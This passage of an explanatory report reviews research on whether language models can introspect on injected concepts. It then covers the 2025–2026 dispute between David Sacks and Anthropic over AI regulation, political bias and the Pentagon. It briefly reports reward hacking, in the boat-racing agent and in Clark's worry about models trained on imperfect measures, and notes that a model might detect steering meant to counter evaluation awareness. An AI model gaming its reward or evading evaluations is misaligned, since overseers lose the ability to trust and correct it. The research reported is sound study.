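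Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found evidence on the other side. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first exchange of a conversation and removed it before asking about it, so the injection was no longer active when the model answered. They then read the model's preferences among nine concepts from one of its last layers. With the most favourable prompt, those preferences carried 1.66 bits of information about which concept had been injected, out of a possible log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17. The model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of an injection can persist and influence an answer without the model recognising them. That is a fair objection, but it makes the disagreement hard to settle from behaviour alone, because a lingering trace and a recognised thought would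 produce the same choice from a list.

The prompt strongly affected the results in that study. Without any background material, injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. After the model had read a document explaining how it might access its earlier states, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. In Llama-3.3-70B, though, the same document reduced accuracy. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that this ability could matter for safety testing, because researchers have proposed steering models to counter evaluation awareness, and a model might detect the steering.

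### An anomaly or an injection?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) accepts that models can detect injections but disputes what that means. Every trial in Lindsey's design is either normal or injected, so "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, and the model's answers cannot show which it is tracking. Singh and colleagues added a third condition, in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and had to keep bringing it up.

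Four open models frequently called these trials injections. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which otherwise reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms, both did so. For three other models, these are the percentages of trials that each called an injection when it could choose only between injection and no injection:

| Model | Nothing done | Real injection | Prompt only |
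|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0 | 10.9 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 | 35.8 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

Gemma would pass Lindsey's test because it had no false alarms and some real detections, but it reported an injection over four times as often when there was only a strange prompt. The original effect did not appear in Qwen2.5-72B.

With only two options, it is arguably reasonable for a model to call a strange prompt an injection, so Singh and colleagues added a third option, "prompt manipulation". This did not help the models tell the two apart. In one version of the test, Llama-3.1-70B labelled 40.2% of real injections as injections and 37.6% as prompt manipulations. The researchers conclude that a general sensitivity to irregularity could explain the results, but they do not conclude that models lack introspection.

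The choice of layer in this experiment weakens the comparison with Claude. Singh and colleagues used whichever layer gave the most accurate detection, which for Llama-3.1-70B was layer 2 of 80. An injection that early comes before nearly all of the model's processing and is similar to altering the input, so it is less surprising that the model confused the two. Lindsey's best results came from injections two-thirds of the way through Claude's layers. Singh and colleagues also had no access to Claude's activations, so they could not check whether Opus 4.1 makes the same mistake.

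### The circuit behind detection

Examining the model's internal workings might separate the explanations if behaviour cannot. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Macar, Yang and colleagues including Lindsey, traced the process in Gemma3-27B. The team injected concepts at layer 37 of 62 and found two groups of features (components of the model's internal computation that respond to particular patterns).

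The first group, "evidence carriers", lies mostly in the layers just after the injection. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each becomes more active as the activations move further in its preferred direction. Together they suppress a second group, the "gates", in later layers. The gates are most active when nothing unusual is happening, and they make the model more likely to answer "no". A strong enough injection shuts them down, which allows the model to report a detection.

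To confirm this, the team injected concepts and reset the 200 leading gates to the values they would have had without an injection. The detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead copied the gates' values from an injected run into a normal one, the model falsely reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the gates had much less effect on the model's ability to name the injected concept. When the researchers began the reply with a claim of detection and had the model fill in the concept, the reset lowered its success rate from 57.7% to 46.2%. Naming therefore relies largely on other mechanisms, as Lederman and Mahowald had argued from behavioural evidence.

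The circuit comes from post-training. Macar and colleagues tested successive versions of OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The version trained to imitate good answers raised many false alarms and could not tell injected trials from normal ones. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In the team's own training runs, DPO produced a detection rate 14.4 percentage points above the false-alarm rate, while imitating only the preferred answers produced one 13.5 points below. This fits Lindsey's finding that pretrained Claude models fail the test, but it does not explain why learning preferences between answers would teach a model to notice injections.

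Post-training may also hide some of the ability, so the usual low success rates may understate what the models can detect. Removing the internal direction associated with refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, with a 7.3% false-alarm rate. A small trained adjustment to one layer raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms.

The circuit is good evidence against a simple bias towards "yes". Macar and colleagues showed that no single direction in the activations accounts for detection, and that for many pairs of concepts, the difference between them triggers detection in either direction. But the circuit does not resolve Singh and colleagues' objection. A general anomaly detector should look roughly like this, with a large set of detectors for different kinds of deviation feeding into one default "no". Lindsey suggested anomaly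 detection as a possible mechanism in the original paper. A more direct test would be to give the model a strange prompt with no injection and see whether the same gates shut down.

Whether anomaly detection counts as introspection depends on the definition. Lindsey allows that a model might register only one property of a thought, such as its being out of place, and an internal anomaly detector could meet that standard. Singh and colleagues require a representation of the model's own processing. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold. Such a rule could be perfectly reliable, but nobody would call it self-aware. Lindsey's weaker definition is reasonable for deciding whether to trust a particular report, but the phrase "introspective awareness" suggests the stronger one, for which there is not yet good evidence.

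### Later work on Claude

Lindsey ran the experiments before the release of Sonnet 4.5, so they don't cover Claude models from autumn 2025 onwards. The closest published follow-up on Claude seems to be Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026). It describes a small collection of internal patterns, the "J-space", each linked to a word. Claude can report these patterns when asked what it is thinking about, and can change them on request. It is less able to report the rest of its processing. The paper extends Lindsey's work on reporting and controlling thoughts, but this is a different test from asking whether the model can detect an injection.

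If a model can report only some of its internal states, its failure to report a state is poor evidence that the state is absent. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) gives an example from November, in which injected "pain" states changed a model's behaviour and remained readable in its activations. The experimenters could train the model to name these states without error. Without that training, it reported them no more often than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

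In December, Shiller reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models for *LLM Introspection* (2026). Shiller, who had inspired a control that Lindsey added to the original paper, called the results "fairly messy" and concluded that other factors explain much of what looks like introspection in open models. The strongest candidates for real introspection are proprietary models that outsiders cannot examine, so Shiller puts the burden on the companies to show that their models are different. For Claude, the three-option test would be an obvious place to start.

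## The dispute with David Sacks and Dario Amodei's reply

The dispute grew out of an older disagreement over who should regulate AI in the United States. Congress had set no national standard, and some states had begun to write their own rules. By October 2025, Anthropic and the White House had taken opposite sides twice.

They first disagreed over a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, proposed in the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's main budget bill of 2025. Anthropic opposed the moratorium, and the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

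California's governor signed SB 53 in September. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols for frontier models, and it exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual gross revenue. Most leading American labs are headquartered in California, so a law there reaches much of the industry. Anthropic was the only major AI lab to back SB 53, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025).

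### Clark's essay and Sacks's accusation

The dispute became public because of an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, which he had first given as a talk at an AI conference in Berkeley. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) compares humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark writes, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

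The optimism in the title is about how far the technology will go, since Clark sees no technical obstacle to much more powerful systems. The fear is that developers grow these systems without fully understanding them. Clark's newest evidence was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed more signs than earlier models of knowing what it was and what situation it was in. An older example was an AI trained in 2016 to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. It learned to circle endlessly through the same high-scoring barrel, setting itself on fire each time, and never finish the race. Clark thinks a language model trained on an imperfect measure of helpfulness has the same problem. AI systems had also begun to write parts of the code for their successors. Clark adds that none of this depends on whether the systems are really self-aware.

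The policy proposals are mild by comparison. Clark wants AI companies to listen to the public, and wants the public to force them to publish data on jobs, mental health, child safety and misaligned systems. But Clark also gave critics something to attack by saying that he expected a crisis and that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things".

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and podcast host who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X on 14 October. "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," he wrote (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration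 in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

Bloomberg columnist Lee (2025) argued in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that the attack reflected months of growing frustration. Sacks denied targeting the company and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. He said Anthropic had chosen to present itself "consistently as a foe of the Trump administration", as Axios reported in *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025).

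### The case for Sacks

Sacks's short posts rest on a serious argument that he had made before Anthropic was his main target. In 2023 he warned on his podcast that the leading AI labs would push for rules only they could comply with, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government*. JD Vance, then a senator, told a hearing in 2024 that premature regulation could "entrench the tech incumbents that we already have".

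As in other industries, much of the cost of complying with a rule goes on lawyers, paperwork and specialised staff, and does not shrink in proportion to a company's size. An established firm can therefore profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its smaller rivals more. Clark could be sincerely afraid and still favour laws that happen to suit Anthropic.

State laws make the problem worse, because a start-up that sells across the country may have to follow many different sets of rules. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". Sacks also argued that the United States was in a race with China, the only other country with the talent and technology to win, so the United States could lose the lead if it delayed at home.

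Sacks's last charge was political bias. He wrote that the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states". Anthropic's hiring of several Biden administration officials irritated Trump's AI staff, according to Varnham O'Regan in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*. Kahn names three of the hires: Ben Buchanan, who helped design Biden's export controls on AI technology; Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the US AI Safety Institute; and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council. Amodei had reportedly called Trump a "feudal warlord" in a Facebook post supporting Kamala Harris. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported that Sacks was still raising the hires in March 2026.

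### Who took which side

Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". He also praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and criticised unnamed labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist", an apparent reference to Elon Musk's xAI. Hoffman disclosed that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in Anthropic. Sacks dismissed him as a funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, and Musk agreed.

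Most of these people had a stake in the dispute. Hoffman's firm had invested in Anthropic, and Musk owned a competitor. Gizmodo noted that Sacks, too, had made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* acknowledges that many critics of the industry would agree with Sacks that frightening talk about AI is self-serving, because it makes the companies seem more powerful and valuable. But it finds the argument unconvincing from Sacks and Musk, who had been able to influence AI policy more directly by working for the president.

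In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, the technology editor Albergotti (2025) judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Albergotti saw a real disagreement about the technology, in which Sacks expected gradual improvement under human supervision while Clark worried about systems that improve themselves. Anthropic was also criticised by people who were more worried about AI than it was. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accepted that its staff were sincere but called the company hypocritical for setting an example that makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build such systems.

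### Amodei's reply, point by point

Amodei replied on 21 October, without naming Sacks, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He promised to correct "inaccurate claims" about the company and made a long list of points, some of which answer the accusation much better than others.

Amodei began his reply with Anthropic's work for the government. In July the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name under Trump) had awarded Anthropic a two-year, $200 million agreement to develop prototypes for national security. Claude ran on classified networks, and federal agencies could have it for $1. FedScoop confirms the $1 offer, though OpenAI and Google made similar ones. Amodei added that Anthropic had publicly praised Trump's AI Action Plan and supported his efforts to expand energy supply. These points fairly answer the charge that Anthropic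 was a "foe" of the administration, but they have no bearing on regulatory capture, because a company can sell to a government and shape its rules at the same time.

Amodei said Anthropic employed both Republicans and Democrats and had former Trump officials on an advisory council. He gave no numbers, so his reply shows only that Anthropic's hiring was not entirely one-sided.

Amodei said Anthropic had objected to a single provision, the moratorium, because it would have stopped states from acting without setting any federal rules. He preferred one national standard to a patchwork of state laws and had proposed one months earlier. Until Congress acted, Anthropic would support careful state laws such as SB 53. This leaves much of the objection to a patchwork unanswered. Sacks and Amodei both said they disliked a patchwork, but Sacks thought it worse than having no rules for the time being,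 while Amodei thought it better.

In his most direct answer, Amodei pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with under $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also said that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. This second argument is weaker than it looks. Regulatory capture is about competitors, and start-ups that train their own models compete with Anthropic, unlike those that build products on Claude.

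Amodei answered the argument about China by saying that the larger danger was American chips in Chinese data centres. He supported export controls on those chips and said Anthropic was the only frontier company to restrict sales of its services to Chinese-controlled companies, at a significant cost in revenue. The lost sales are some evidence that the company will give up money for its principles. But he had changed the subject, because state laws could still do damage even if export controls mattered more.

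Amodei also disagreed with the White House about chip exports, and cited two Republican senators in support of his view. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the restrictions had not slowed China down, and Nvidia had won permission to sell its H20 chip there in return for 15% of the revenue, as Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*. In January 2026 Amodei compared the export of advanced Nvidia chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", a remark that the journalist Thompson later put to Clark.

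Amodei said little about the accusation of fear-mongering. He said that Anthropic spoke honestly about risks and quoted Vice President Vance on maximising the good that AI does and minimising the bad. A list of government contracts can't show whether Clark's fears are exaggerated, because that depends on the technology.

### How well the capture charge holds up

The simplest version of the charge fails because SB 53 exempts small companies. Regulatory capture in Sacks's sense requires a rule that burdens small companies more than large ones. The law's costs fall on large companies, including Anthropic, whose revenue was far above the threshold.

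The behaviour of those companies also counts against Sacks. If SB 53 protected established labs from competition, several of them should have wanted it, but only Anthropic supported it. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* adds that a truly sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't make an enemy of the federal government. This argument is weaker, because a company acting in its own interest can still plan badly.

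A critic could fairly reply that SB 53 was probably easier for Anthropic to comply with than for rivals with weaker safety practices, because Anthropic already published a safety policy and system cards. But that would be an advantage over companies its own size, whereas Sacks complained about harm to start-ups. A fast-growing start-up could also cross the law's $500 million revenue threshold soon after becoming a serious competitor, although by then it could presumably afford to publish a safety protocol.

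The best reply to the point about SB 53's exemption is that it applies to only one law, while Sacks complained of a "frenzy" of state regulation. By opposing the moratorium, Anthropic helped to leave states free to pass other laws, including any that make no allowance for start-ups. Even so, the Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible". Anthropic did favour rules it could easily comply with, but the evidence does not show that it was trying to hold back smaller rivals.

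### Is Claude politically biased?

Amodei denied that Anthropic's models were "uniquely" biased and cited two outside studies from 2025. He said the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, had found in January that Claude Sonnet 3.5 was less biased than the models of most other major providers. In a Stanford study in May, users rated many models from other companies as more biased than Anthropic's.

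The Manhattan Institute result deserves some extra weight because a conservative group had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. But both studies compared Claude with other models. Their findings are evidence against the claim that Claude is "uniquely" biased, but it could be less biased than most models and still lean to one side. Both studies also predate the models that Anthropic was selling in October.

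Amodei pointed to the company's own tests. The Haiku 4.5 system card describes how Anthropic asks a model for arguments on each side of a political issue and compares the two answers for length, tone, hedging and willingness to engage. In the default mode, Haiku 4.5 gave markedly uneven answers 5.3% of the time, a large improvement over Haiku 3.5 and level with Sonnet 4.5.

The picture changes with extended thinking, an optional mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. These are the rates for both modes together:

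| Model | Markedly uneven pairs of answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.3% |

If the two modes contributed equally to these averages, then with extended thinking Haiku 4.5 was uneven in nearly 15% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in just over 1%. Extended thinking seems to have made Sonnet 4.5 more even-handed and Haiku 4.5 less so. Amodei's claim of "rapid progress" holds for Sonnet 4.5 and for Haiku 4.5 in its default mode, but Haiku 4.5 with extended thinking was probably no better than Opus 4.1.

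None of these figures measures which way a model leans. Anthropic gives one example in each direction. Haiku 4.5 wrote full prose for abolishing mandatory minimum prison sentences and a terser case for keeping them. On guns, it wrote prose against more regulation and bullet points in favour. In both cases it supplied arguments for each side. The test doesn't cover opinions a model may volunteer without being asked for an argument, and it includes no other company's models. It is decent evidence that Claude will argue either side on request, but much weaker evidence on whether Claude is "woke".

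### Relations with the administration since October 2025

On 4 December 2025 Amodei met administration officials and senators from both parties in Washington. Anthropic called the meetings "productive and substantive". The $200 million agreement then led to a much worse conflict. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. After negotiations failed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in spring 2026, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and contractors on Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In June the government also imposed export controls on two Claude models, Mythos and Fable, and lifted them within weeks.

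Personal relations then improved. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that Anthropic was "back on the right side" (Curi, 2026), and Trump had dinner with Amodei on 27 September. In August, Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, had repeated his accusation of regulatory capture (Fortune, 2026).

In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one of the Pentagon's two legal designations unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by 2 to 1. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court probably would.
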